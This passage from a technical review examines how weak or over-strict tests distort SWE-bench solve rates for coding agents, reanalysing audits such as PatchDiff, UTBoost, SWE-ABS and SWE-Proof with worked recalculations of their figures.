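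They kept a separate count of leaked solutions, where the issue or the comments under it already contained the answer. The report for sympy-16669 included the exact code needed. Other reports gave only a hint. In one Django issue, password reset links stayed valid after the user changed their email address, and the reporter suggested adding the address to the function that generates the link's token.

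The thesis relabelled the same 251 patches, so there are two sets of results:

| Label | 2024 paper | 2025 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 19 |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 33 |
| Different files or functions changed | 9 | 10 |
| **All weak-test cases** | **78 (31.08%)** | **62 (24.70%)** |
| **Leaked solutions** | **82 (32.67%)** | **84 (33.47%)** |
| **Neither problem** | **91** | **105** |
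| Solve rate counting only patches with neither problem | 3.97% | 4.58% |

Summaries give different shares for weak tests because some use the 2024 total, 31.08%, and others use the total after relabelling, 24.70%. A third figure, 12.75%, covers only the 32 incorrect fixes from 2024, without the incomplete fixes or the patches in different places. All three are shares of the 251 confirmed passes. Relabelling cut the weak-test total by 16, about a fifth, although the patches had not changed.

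### Why the fall to 3.97% overstates the problem

The best-known result of *SWE-Bench+* is that SWE-agent's solve rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97% once the leaked solutions and weak-test cases are removed. But the first figure counts 286 patches, while the second starts from the 251 whose passes were confirmed in the logs. Those 251 are 10.94% of the 2,294 tasks, so about 1.5 points of the fall come from dropping the 35 unconfirmed patches. Removing only the 78 weak-test cases from the 251 leaves 173 patches, or 7.5% of tasks. Using the thesis's labels instead leaves 189, or 8.2%.

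The rest of the fall comes from leaked solutions. A patch copied from the issue is weak evidence that the agent could have found the fix alone, but it may still be correct, and a correct patch isn't a false pass.

Aleithan also tested how much the leaks had helped another agent, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o. It had solved 94 issues, 64 of which contained a solution or a hint. With the solutions and hints deleted from the text, the agent still solved 39 of the 64. Treating every leaked task as unsolved is therefore too harsh, at least for this agent.

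After the deletion, the agent solved 11 of the 16 issues that had contained a full solution, 25 of the 45 that had contained only hints, and one of the three that had contained both. (These add up to 37 solved issues, but the thesis gives a total of 39.) Because these rates are from after the deletion, the higher rate for full solutions suggests, if anything, that the agent had depended less on them than on hints. Aleithan instead takes it as a sign that full solutions had been more useful to the agent. The groups are small, and agents don't always succeed twice on the same task, so the agent might have failed some of these issues on a second attempt even with the text unchanged.

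### How far to trust the labels

Some of the weak-test labels are based on little evidence. In Aleithan's example, an issue in the plotting library matplotlib, the agent changed `cbook.py` and the developers changed `_axes.py`. Changing a different file is a good reason to look more closely at a patch, but it doesn't show that the patch fails. In a study of 177 correct patches that Wu and colleagues cite, some patches changed a different location from the developers'.

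Even the thesis's example of an incorrect fix is doubtful. Django ticket 32517 asks for a way to go through an `OrderedSet`, a set that remembers the order of its elements, in reverse. Django stores the elements as the keys of a dictionary. Aleithan writes that the developers' patch reverses the whole dictionary while the agent's reverses only its keys, so that the outputs are entirely different. In Python, however, reversing a dictionary gives its keys in reverse order:

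```python
d = {'a': None, 'b': None}
list(reversed(d))         # ['b', 'a']
list(reversed(d.keys()))  # ['b', 'a']
```

If that is the only difference between the patches, they behave identically and the agent's patch is correct.

Aleithan tried to confirm the labels with new tests. A tool called TestEnhancer prompted GPT-4 with the faulty code, the reference patch and the original tests to write 20 fail-to-pass and 20 pass-to-pass tests for each task. The trial covered 49 weak-test cases from projects other than Django. In 18 of them, the input was too long for GPT-4 or the tests didn't run. Of the other 31 patches, six failed at least one new test.

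The other 25 may still be wrong, because a general request for more tests can easily miss the one input that would expose the error. But the evidence on those 25 is a reader's judgement, and the Django example shows how such a judgement can be wrong.

### How PatchDiff compares two patches

PatchDiff looks specifically for inputs on which two patches behave differently. Wang and colleagues applied it to the 877 patches with which three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) had passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It works in these steps:

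1. It traces function calls to find target functions, through which a test can exercise the code that the patches changed.
2. It gives a language model, GPT-4o-mini, information about the patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that separate the two patches.
3. It runs the tests on both versions, tries to repair tests that are themselves broken, and keeps those that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
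4. It discards any test that enters the project's code through a function other than a target, because that test also examines something else.
5. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. The test has to pass all 20 times with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

The last step removes most tests that fail at random, though one that rarely does so could get through. PatchDiff skips patches identical to the reference patch.

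General-purpose test generators did much worse than PatchDiff. Wang and colleagues tried two of them, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 passing patches that ran on a recent enough version of Python. PatchDiff found a difference for 56 of these patches, while Pynguin and CoverUp found none. Much of that gap arose because the two tools often produced no tests. Pynguin kept crashing and produced a test file for only three patches, while CoverUp had trouble setting up the projects' environments and produced one for 40. The comparison therefore reflects how hard these projects are to test automatically more than which tool picks the best inputs.

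Wang and colleagues ran the full developer test suite on the same 877 patches as a separate check. The two methods gave these results:

| Agent | Passing patches | Fail the full developer suite | Differ from the reference patch in PatchDiff's tests | Differ, but pass the full suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 | 74 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 | 81 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 | 60 |
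| **Total** | **877** | **68 (7.8%)** | **260 (29.6%)** | **215 (24.5%)** |

According to the paper's abstract, 7.8% of "all patches" count as correct while failing the developers' tests, but that figure is 68 of the 877 passing patches. Those 68 failures are 4.5% of the 1,500 tasks that the three agents attempted in total.

The overlap between the columns shows how much PatchDiff misses. All 68 patches that fail the full suite must differ from the reference patch, since each fails a test that the reference passes. PatchDiff found a difference for only 45 of them and missed the other 23, about a third. Some of the patches that neither method flagged therefore probably differ too.

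### What the differences looked like

A difference alone does not prove that a patch is incorrect, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. The first author read the issue, the two patches and the test results, and discussed unclear cases with a second author. They judged 22 patches incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

Eleven of the 22 incorrect patches solve the reported problem but break something else, like CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714. Six are partial fixes. In scikit-learn-14496, for example, a clustering method crashed when the user set its minimum sample size as a fraction between 0 and 1. LearnByInteract's patch corrected only some of the affected code, so certain fractions still cause an error. Three others contain a harmful, unnecessary change. In django-15104, LearnByInteract fixed the faulty line but also repeated a neighbouring one, which puts duplicate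 entries in a list. The last two contain coding errors, such as the undefined name in sympy-20801.

Eleven of the 22 also failed the full developer suite. The other 11 passed every functional test the developers wrote, so running more of the existing tests would not have caught them.

Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the developers' version because the agent changed something the developers left alone, and only four because the agent left out a change the developers made. The extra changes are often additional safety checks or special cases, which can make a program more robust but can also introduce faults. Of the 21 patches with an extra change, 8 were incorrect (38%), compared with 14 of the other 56 (25%), though these numbers are too small to establish a real difference.

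### From 77 patches to an estimate of 11%

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong. The published counts are enough to reconstruct this:

- 22 of the 77 inspected patches are incorrect. At the same rate, about 74 of all 260 differing patches would be.
- Another 23 patches fail the full developer suite although PatchDiff found no difference. Adding them gives about 97.
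- 97 of 877 passing patches is 11.1%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.
- 97 of 1,500 attempted tasks is 6.5%, so the average solve rate is about 6.5 percentage points too high.

The paper's results section gives this inflation as 6.4 percentage points, which is 11.0% of the agents' average solve rate of 58.5%. The abstract gives 6.2, including in the programme of the ICSE 2026 software engineering conference. The counts support 6.4 or 6.5, so 6.2 is probably left over from an earlier calculation.

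Another way to estimate the number of wrong patches is to count all 68 that failed the full suite and extrapolate only to the 215 differing patches that passed it. The sample contained 66 of those 215, and 11 were incorrect. This gives about 104 wrong patches, or 11.8% of the passing patches. Without extrapolation, the team showed 79 patches to be wrong (the 68 failures plus the 11 from the sample), or 9.0%.

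The 11% estimate depends far more on how the 51 uncertain patches are counted than on sampling error. Wang and colleagues give a margin of 9.39 percentage points for results from their sample, which would move the estimate by less than three points in either direction. The next table repeats the calculation with different assumptions. Only the first row corresponds to the paper's estimate, and the other two are calculated from its counts.

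| Assumption about the 51 uncertain patches | Wrong patches among the 877 | Average solve rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| None are wrong | 97 (11%) | 52.0% |
| Half are wrong | 183 (21%) | 46.2% |
| All are wrong | 269 (31%) | 40.5% |

In all three rows, the 594 patches that neither method flagged count as correct. Some of them are probably incorrect, because PatchDiff missed a third of the differences it could have found in the patches that failed the full suite. The 11% is therefore closer to a low estimate than a middle one.

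The result also comes from just three agents, which solved between 53.0% and 62.2% of tasks in Wang and colleagues' study. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by September 2025, with a median solve rate of 46.6% and a maximum of 76.8%. A stronger agent might make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, but it also passes harder tasks, where a subtle mistake may be more likely. Yu, Cao and colleagues later covered 30 agents, running strengthened tests on all the patches but inspecting only a sample by hand.

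SWE-agent with GPT-4 produced 112 passing patches on the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In a thesis, Aleithan attributes 19 of those passes (17%) to weak tests. This is somewhat higher than the other study's 11%, but well below the share we would get by counting every uncertain patch as wrong. The two studies used different agents and labelling rules, so even this rough agreement may be partly luck.

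### Is a different patch a wrong patch?

Some differences are legitimate, so 29.6%, the share of patches that differ, is not an error rate. Of the four patches that Wang and colleagues cleared, two differ only because the developers had also changed something unrelated to the issue, and two differ only on invalid inputs, for which no particular behaviour is required.

Sometimes the developers' patch looks like the faulty one. The issue in sympy-23262 concerns how the library writes tuples, which are fixed sequences of values, as Python code. A one-element tuple needs a comma after the element, as in `(1,)`. The developers' patch adds that comma to every tuple, so the lines shown in the paper would write an empty tuple as `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. LearnByInteract's patch adds no comma to an empty tuple. A test on this input separates the two patches, but the result favours the agent's.

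The 51 uncertain patches are harder to judge. In matplotlib-25311, a user couldn't save a figure with `pickle`, Python's tool for storing objects, because an attribute called `canvas` can't be stored. CodeStory's patch sets the attribute to `None` when saving and leaves it that way after loading. Wang and colleagues describe this as common practice. The developers' patch looks up `canvas` whenever the program needs it, so it is still available after loading. The issue contains no requirement either way. Both patches would satisfy someone who only wanted to save the figure, but CodeStory's would cause a new bug in a program that uses `canvas` after loading.

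The settled cases, of which 22 were wrong and 4 correct, are not a reliable basis for extrapolation, because it is easier to prove a patch wrong than to prove it correct. One valid input with a bad result proves that a patch is wrong. Clearing a patch that behaves differently requires showing that the difference doesn't matter, and a short issue report often gives too little information for that. Correct patches are therefore more likely than incorrect ones to end up as uncertain.

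How to count the 51 uncertain patches depends on what "correct" means. If a patch only has to do what the issue asks and leave existing behaviour intact, an agent can choose any behaviour the issue doesn't specify. Most of the uncertain patches should then count as correct, and the estimate stays near 11%. If a patch has to behave like the reference patch, every known difference counts against it. That makes 283 of the 877 patches wrong, or 32%, including the four that Wang and colleagues cleared and any that differ because the developers made the mistake. Nobody asked the users and maintainers what they wanted, but it probably lies between these two standards.

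The choice of which patches to remove also affects comparisons between agents. LearnByInteract's published solve rate is 7.2 points higher than OpenHands's. Removing only the patches that fail the full developer suite reduces the lead to 6.4 points, while removing every patch that PatchDiff flagged reduces it to 2.2.

Wu and colleagues therefore report the three verdicts from the sample as they stand, and treat any extension to all 877 patches as dependent on the study's sampling assumptions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives a similarly cautious summary of earlier audits, reporting that many patches judged correct "behave differently from the reference fix".

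## What happens to the scores when the tests are strengthened?

Reading patches one at a time is slow, so the closest inspections covered only a few agents. Researchers can instead write stronger tests once and run them on every patch agents have already submitted.

Adding tests can lower a score or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. A patch has to pass every test, so any patch that passes the enlarged set also passes the original tests. Wu and colleagues state that this holds when the patches stay the same, the tests give the same result on every run, and all the old tests still count.

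New tests can also lower scores by rejecting correct patches, for example by requiring one particular wording of an error message, so a lower score is no evidence that the new tests are good. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks and passes 300, with 270 correct patches and 30 incorrect ones, and the tests wrongly reject another 20 correct patches. Its solve rate is 60%, but its true rate is 58%, since it wrote 290 correct patches. If added tests then reject 28 of the incorrect passing patches and 12 of the correct ones, the solve rate falls to 52%. That is six points below the true rate, a larger error than the original two points, even though 70% of the new rejections were right.

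### UTBoost

UTBoost, which Yu, Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, adds new tests and repairs the parser that reads test results from the log. GPT-4o writes the tests, given the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project's files. It picks the three files where new tests most likely belong, narrows the choice to functions or classes and then to lines, and writes the tests with the imports they need. The method generates 61 versions of the tests for each task, most of them with high randomness so that they differ.

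UTBoost runs the new tests on the program with the reference patch and again with the agent's patch, and flags the task if the results differ. Two authors then read the tests and both patches and decided together whether the original tests were too weak.

They applied this to SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, using the patches on both leaderboards in December 2024. SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes from the original benchmark. The two sets share some tasks, so the weak tasks in the table below total 36 without duplicates.

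| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with weak tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Passing patches for those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Of these, rejected by the new tests | 170 (28%) | 92 (16%) |
| Passes overturned by the repaired parser alone | 64 | 79 |
| Passes overturned by the tests, the parser or both | 176 | 169 |

The percentages apply only to tasks whose tests UTBoost had already identified as weak, so they are much higher than the share of all passing patches it rejects.

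On Verified, the repaired parser overturned nearly as many patches as the new tests did (79 compared with 92). The combined total was 169, so only two patches were overturned by both. On Lite, the same arithmetic implies that 58 of the 64 patches the parser overturned also failed the new tests. The repaired parser changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks, but few verdicts changed as a result, because misreading a test's result the same way every time does no harm.

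The effect on the leaderboard was small. Amazon's Q Developer Agent lost seven passes and fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and devlo lost three and fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied for first place. In all, 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on the Lite leaderboard changed rank.

UTBoost probably misses many wrong patches. Under UTBoost, an OpenHands entry lost six of its 265 passes. Wang and colleagues examined an OpenHands entry that also had 265 passes, and 19 of its patches failed when they ran all the tests the developers had already written.

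### Why 26 weak tasks became 10

The UTBoost paper, by Yu, Zhu and colleagues, counts 26 of the 500 Verified tasks as strengthened, while a later comparison by Yu, Cao and colleagues counts only 10. Neither paper explains the difference, but the two teams used different criteria. Yu, Zhu and colleagues counted tasks whose tests they judged too weak after seeing how patches from 2024 behaved. Yu, Cao and colleagues counted a task only if UTBoost's tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests and came from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025.

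The most likely explanation is that the newer agents no longer made the mistakes that the added tests catch on the other 16 tasks. The original tests for those tasks are still as weak as before. The number of tasks counted as "strengthened" therefore depends on whose patches the researchers run, and a task outside that count may still have weak tests.

### How SWE-ABS writes its tests

The method in *SWE-ABS*, which Yu, Cao and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has six steps:

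1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes more tests, including some for unusual cases. It runs them with the reference patch in place and changes the inputs or expected results until they all pass.
2. The model rereads its tests and loosens any that are tied to the reference patch, for example because they require an exact error message or an order of results that the issue doesn't ask for.
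3. A technique called program slicing finds the code that the patch affects or depends on. Starting from the changed lines, it collects earlier lines that set values they use and later lines that use values they set. It stays within the same function or class.
4. A coverage tool lists which of these lines the tests have not run, and the model writes tests for them.
5. The model writes up to two patches for each task that are subtly wrong but pass the original tests. Three further model judgments, decided by majority vote, establish whether each patch concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference patch.
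6. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, the model writes another test that catches it. If a patch that the vote found equivalent to the reference patch fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

The wrong patches in the fifth step are called mutants, after mutation testing, an older technique that makes small changes to a program and checks whether its tests fail. Traditional tools make mechanical changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. SWE-ABS asks instead for mistakes that a programmer might make, such as overlooking the spelling "No" in astropy-14365.

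Loosening a test is difficult. In astropy-13033, removing a required column from a table of time series data produced a confusing error message about the first column instead of the missing one. One of the model's initial tests passed only if the message matched the reference patch's exactly. The loosened version allows other wording, but the message must still contain "expected", "found" and "first column", along with the column names `time` and `flux`.

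This would accept some rewordings, but it would still reject a patch whose message was "required column 'time' is missing", even though that message is clear, true and close to what the user wanted.

### Almost one passing patch in five rejected

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the final tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The middle column of results leaves out 53 tasks whose new tests they had to correct by hand.

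| | UTBoost | SWE-ABS without the 53 tasks | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one newly rejected patch | 10 | 206 | 251 |
| Passing patches rejected | 105 (1.0%) | 1,683 (15.2%) | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Average fall in solve rate, in points | 0.70 | 11.22 | 14.56 |
| Rank correlation with the original leaderboard | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The average solve rate fell from about 73.6% to 59.0%. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code lost 83 of its 394 passes, dropping from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The new leader was live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 65.40%. The best score on the leaderboard therefore fell by 13.4 points; the often-quoted 16.6 is the drop in TRAE's own score.

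All 30 agents changed rank, but the original and new rankings still broadly agree. Their rank correlation is 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. (An appendix to the paper gives 0.79, but the ranks it lists work out at about 0.83.) The original scores were also close together, with many ties and only 8.4 points between first place and thirtieth, so losing a few more patches than a neighbour could move an agent several places. Bloop, for example, rose from 25th to 14th because it lost 11.6 points while most of the agents around it lost more.

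A second leaderboard in the same paper covers 29 models that work only through the command line, with scores from 8.0% to 74.4%. The new tests rejected between 21% and 34% of each model's passing patches, but no model moved more than three places. The correlation between the published ranks before and after the change is 0.99. Weak tests made it hard to rank the top agents against each other, but they still clearly separated strong models from weak ones.

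### Where the improvement over UTBoost comes from

Yu, Cao and colleagues write that SWE-ABS strengthens 25.1 times as many tasks as UTBoost. The initial tests alone account for 190 of the 251 strengthened tasks, and they lowered the average solve rate by 10.34 points, about 70% of the total drop. Adding the coverage step increased the drop to 11.30 points, and adding the mutants increased it to 14.56.

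So SWE-ABS had most of its advantage over UTBoost before it used coverage or mutants. Two differences could explain this. UTBoost used GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, and its test writer received the issue and the original tests but not the reference patch. Nobody ran UTBoost with GPT-5 or gave it the reference patch, so it's unclear how much each difference mattered. SWE-ABS does seem to work with more than one model, however. On a random sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 and the open model GLM-4.7 each strengthened the tests for 31, and scores fell by an average of 19.40 and 15.93 points, respectively.

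SWE-ABS costs about $2.50 per task, and UTBoost costs $1.60. Running SWE-ABS on a full benchmark of 500 tasks would cost about $1,250, much less than paying people to examine 11,041 patches.

### The same test on SWE-bench Pro

Yu, Cao and colleagues also applied the method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several languages. In 97 of them (64.7%), the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests, and the average solve rate of the 13 available agents fell by 16.46 percentage points. Python had the highest share of affected tasks (49 of 65) and TypeScript the lowest (2 of 11).

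The paper's conference slides present this rate as higher than the 50.2% for Verified, but the two samples differ. The team chose the 150 Pro tasks from those with at least one passing patch. The 500 Verified tasks include some that no agent had solved, which can't count as strengthened because there is no passing patch to reject. If both samples included only tasks with a passing patch, the gap would be smaller and might disappear.

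The result does support the more modest conclusion that a benchmark can be hard and still have weak tests. The best agent solved only 45.89% of SWE-bench Pro. Human reviewers had already edited the benchmark's tests, but mainly to remove irrelevant or overly broad ones, which does not help catch wrong patches that pass the remaining tests.

### How many of the rejections are right?

The abstract of *SWE-ABS* calls the 2,184 rejected patches "semantically incorrect". Its appendix defines an incorrect patch as one that passes the original tests but fails the new ones, so the claim is only as reliable as the new tests. Three checks provide evidence about how reliable those tests are.

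The team read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 had tests that depended on details of the reference patch, despite two automatic steps meant to prevent this. In pytest-7205, for example, the test framework pytest crashed when it tried to display certain binary values. The developers' fix shortens the displayed text to 42 characters, a limit that isn't in the issue. A new test enforced that limit, so a patch that stopped the crash but displayed longer text would have failed.

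The team corrected or removed these tests before producing the published results. The team describes 53 of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as Wu and colleagues point out, this is the share of tasks with a faulty test. It doesn't show what share of correct patches the tests reject.

The corrected tasks make up about a tenth of the benchmark but account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or 23%. Without them, the share of rejected patches is 15.2%, a lower figure that readers who doubt the corrections can use instead.

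Readers can easily overlook a faulty test. In *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), two engineers independently checked 65 benchmark tasks for any kind of fault in the description or the tests. They eventually agreed that 51 were faulty, but in 21 of those, one of them had at first accepted the task. Some over-strict tests may therefore remain in SWE-ABS too, even after a reading of 500 tasks.

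The automatic check for over-strict tests in the sixth step is also weak. It needs correct patches that are written differently from the reference patch, and SWE-ABS gets these only by accident, when a patch that was supposed to be wrong turns out to be correct. In matplotlib-20826, the model described a fault to introduce, then produced a copy of the reference patch with one comment missing. The vote correctly classified the two as equivalent, and in a sample of 100 mutants it agreed with human labels 98% of the time. But a patch that differs only in a comment will pass any test that the reference patch passes, so it can't reveal an over-strict test.

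Two authors classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand, producing the list of logic errors, incomplete fixes and other faults. None of the published categories covers patches that turned out to be correct, so the exercise gives an idea of what kinds of error the tests catch, but no estimate of how often they reject a correct patch. Some rejections are disputable, such as those of the 25 patches for django-10973 that leave a numeric password unconverted.

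Each rejected patch behaves differently from the reference patch on some input, because the reference patch passes all the new tests. A patch that differs may still be correct, and Wang and colleagues classified most of the differing patches they inspected as uncertain. The tests in SWE-ABS went through more filtering, so a larger share of its rejections may be justified, but Yu, Cao and colleagues did not sort the rejected patches into incorrect, correct and uncertain. If a quarter of the rejections were unjustified, 14.8% of the patches that passed the original tests would be wrong, and if half were, 9.9% would be.

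SWE-ABS can also miss errors. Its slicing doesn't follow a patch's effects into other functions, and it writes at most two mutants per task, so some of the 8,857 patches that survived are probably wrong. The two kinds of mistake bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the published data don't show which effect is larger.

### How well can models write tests that judge patches?

One way to check generated tests is to run them on many patches already labelled correct or incorrect. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, did this with 619 tasks, most of them from SWE-bench Pro, and 82,579 patches written by coding agents. They labelled 27,749 patches correct because they passed the official hidden tests and 54,830 incorrect because they failed them. Each task has an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches.

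They had twelve combinations of model and agent software write tests for each issue, and measured three things. The tests should fail on the original program and pass with the reference patch. They should accept the correct patches, and they should reject the incorrect ones. These are some of the results:

| Model | Tests fail before the reference patch and pass after it | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Everything right |
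|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 74.12% | 76.47% | 5.49% |

The last column shows the share of tasks on which the tests met the first condition and their verdict on every patch matched its label. GPT-5.6-sol did best, at 57 of 619 tasks, though its lead over the next two models is not statistically significant. Its tests also rejected more incorrect patches than any other model's, but only because they were strict, and they rejected half of the correct patches too.

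The last column is a severe standard because an average task requires about 134 verdicts, and a single wrong one fails the task. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks on which all their trial models easily wrote a test that failed before the reference patch and passed after it. A low score is therefore unsurprising, and 9.21% doesn't mean that the tests are wrong nine times out of ten. The middle columns better show how the tests perform on a typical patch.

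The result matters for SWE-ABS because showing that a test fails on the original program and passes on the repaired one is much easier than showing that it classifies other patches correctly. In SWE-ABS, the model revises the tests until they accept the reference patch. But SWE-ABS didn't run them on a large collection of correct patches whose code differs from the reference, and GPT-5.6-sol's tests did worst on such patches.

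The labels in *SWEPATCHTEST* can be wrong because they come from the official hidden tests. If an incorrect patch passes those tests, the benchmark labels it correct, and a generated test that rightly rejects it loses credit. Lu and colleagues tried to limit this by using a language model to screen out tasks with weak or over-strict official tests, then reviewing its decisions by hand.

One of their examples shows how unclear the right answer can be. In Caddy-4774, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6-sol's test failed on the original program and passed with the reference patch, but its results differed from the labels in two ways. It didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also required an error message when the setting was empty,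 which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so requiring the error is unjustified, and the official tests' requirement of a certain order may be too.

### Repairing tests in both directions

UTBoost and SWE-ABS re-examined only patches that had already passed, so their scores could only fall. For Longtail-SWE, a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 less common programming languages, Dobrovolskii and colleagues looked for tests that reject correct patches as well as tests that accept wrong ones. One model attempts each task, and others use its attempt to judge whether the description and tests are fair. Another model then makes repairs. It can add tests, loosen them or clarify the description, but it doesn't change the reference patch.

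In one of their repairs, the added tests caught an incomplete patch that had passed the original tests. The task, cardano-ledger-5671, comes from software for the Cardano cryptocurrency and is to remove declarations called `NoThunks` instances from error types throughout the code. A patch by Claude Opus 5.5 removed many of them but left five in one part of the program. It passed because the original tests checked only five types, all from a different part. The repaired tests check many more types, and when the team ran them on the same patch, 5 of 74 checks failed, one for each remaining declaration.

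This rejection is easier to defend than the one in django-10973. The issue calls for the removal everywhere, so the added tests enforce a written requirement rather than one inferred from the reference patch's behavior.

Another repair made the tests less strict. The task amoc-193 is to make a program accept descriptions written as binaries, the format of ordinary strings in Elixir, as well as in the older format it already accepted. Three patches by Opus 5.5 did this but failed because the tests also required the program to convert descriptions in the older format, which isn't part of the issue. For those descriptions, the repaired tests check only that the program still processes them, and the same three patches pass.

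For 63 of the released tasks, the repairs left the description unchanged, so Dobrovolskii and colleagues could run the old and new tests on the same patches. Opus 5.5's average solve rate over three attempts rose from 29.1% to 67.2%. A smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, rose from 15.2% to 31.0% over ten attempts. Scores could rise because the repairs changed or removed old tests as well as adding new ones, whereas adding tests alone can only lower scores.

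The size of the increase is probably not typical of other benchmarks. Dobrovolskii and colleagues deliberately kept tasks whose tests seemed to depend on unstated names or incidental details, intending to repair the tests. An earlier version of their method would have discarded those tasks. They also revised some tests after studying patches that agents had submitted, which makes the final tests more likely to suit those patches.

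## Can a formal specification catch what tests miss?

A test suite checks a patch on a finite list of inputs, however many tests researchers add. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which states in a precise logical language what the program must do, and then proves that the program does it for every input the specification covers.

Take the function relu again, where a program that always returns zero passes every test with a negative input. A specification for relu could be:

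```
for every number x:
    if x > 0,  then relu(x) = x
    if x <= 0, then relu(x) = 0
```

A verifier is software that checks such claims without trying examples. It works out from the code what the program returns for an unknown `x`, then checks whether both lines follow. For the program that always returns zero, the first line would require 0 to equal every positive number, so no proof exists. The position paper *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* points out that proving a program violates its specification produces a concrete counterexample, such as `x = 3`.

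A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be too weak. If it required only that the result is never negative, a verifier would accept a program that always returns zero. A specification can also have preconditions, which limit the inputs it covers, and the proof then doesn't apply to other inputs.

### One task in SWE-Proof

Earlier work on verified code mostly used small exercises that came with a specification. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built specifications, programs and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, separately in three formal languages, Nagini, Lean and Velvet. Nagini adds logical conditions to Python. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small trusted program checks. Velvet works inside Lean and leaves most of the proving to an automatic solver.

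In the task matplotlib-24177, a user draws a certain kind of histogram and the axis doesn't extend far enough, so part of the plot is cut off. Matplotlib was calculating the limits from a simplified set of points, with some of the originals missing. The Lean specification describes the box that should enclose the plot. Leaving out the case with no points, its main conditions are:

```
-- every point lies inside the box
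∀ v ∈ verts, xmin ≤ v.1 ∧ v.1 ≤ xmax ∧ ymin ≤ v.2 ∧ v.2 ≤ ymax

-- each side of the box touches some point
∃ a ∈ verts, a.1 = xmin
∃ b ∈ verts, b.1 = xmax
∃ c ∈ verts, c.2 = ymin
∃ d ∈ verts, d.2 = ymax
```

Here `∀` means "for every", `∃` means "there is", and `v.1` and `v.2` are a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates. The first group of conditions rules out the original bug, and the second rules out boxes that are too large. Suppose the points are (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1), and simplification drops the middle one. The faulty code then returns a box of height 1. Each side of the box touches a point, so it meets the second group of conditions, but it fails the first because (1, 5) lies outside it.

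The repaired code calls an existing function that can return either a simplified set of points or all of them. Proving that function correct too, along with everything it calls, would soon become unmanageable. Ma and colleagues instead assume, as an axiom, that with simplification off, the function returns exactly the original points, in order. The program is a loop that starts with the first point and widens the box whenever a later point lies outside it. The proof shows that, given the axiom, this loop meets the specification for every possible list of points.

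All of this concerns a Lean program, while matplotlib is written in Python. The task therefore also includes a Python patch that makes the same change. Each part has to pass its own checks:

| Part | Main checks |
|---|---|
| Specification | The faulty code must fail it. Language models try to write wrong programs that satisfy it and correct programs that don't. |
| Axiom | A test program calls the real function on many inputs, and one violation is enough to reject the axiom. |
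| Lean program | Lean must accept the proof. Most small deliberate changes to the program must make verification fail. The program must also agree with the patched Python function on generated inputs, usually at least 100,000 of them. |
| Python patch | It must pass the hidden tests. A language model compares it with the Lean program step by step. |

The model that writes the specification is given the reference patch and the hidden tests. The specification is meant to be at least as strict as the tests, so that any patch equivalent to a verified program will pass them.

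### How many passing patches survived the audit?

Ma and colleagues first gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 tasks with no specification. It passed the hidden tests on 425 of them (85.0%). A language model then searched each passing patch for an input on which it behaved differently from the reference patch. A test counted against the agent's patch only if it failed with that patch and passed with the reference patch. After this audit, 291 tasks (58.2%) still counted as solved.

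The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. The paper gives this share as 26.8%, but that figure is the drop in the solve rate across all tasks, in percentage points. On 242 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the same audit overturned about 72% of the passing patches, cutting the solve rate from 61.2% to 17.4%.

In these figures, the evidence against a patch is a new test rather than a proof. Like PatchDiff and SWE-ABS, the audit searches for stronger tests, but it targets one patch at a time. It can miss errors, and an inconclusive search counts in the patch's favour.

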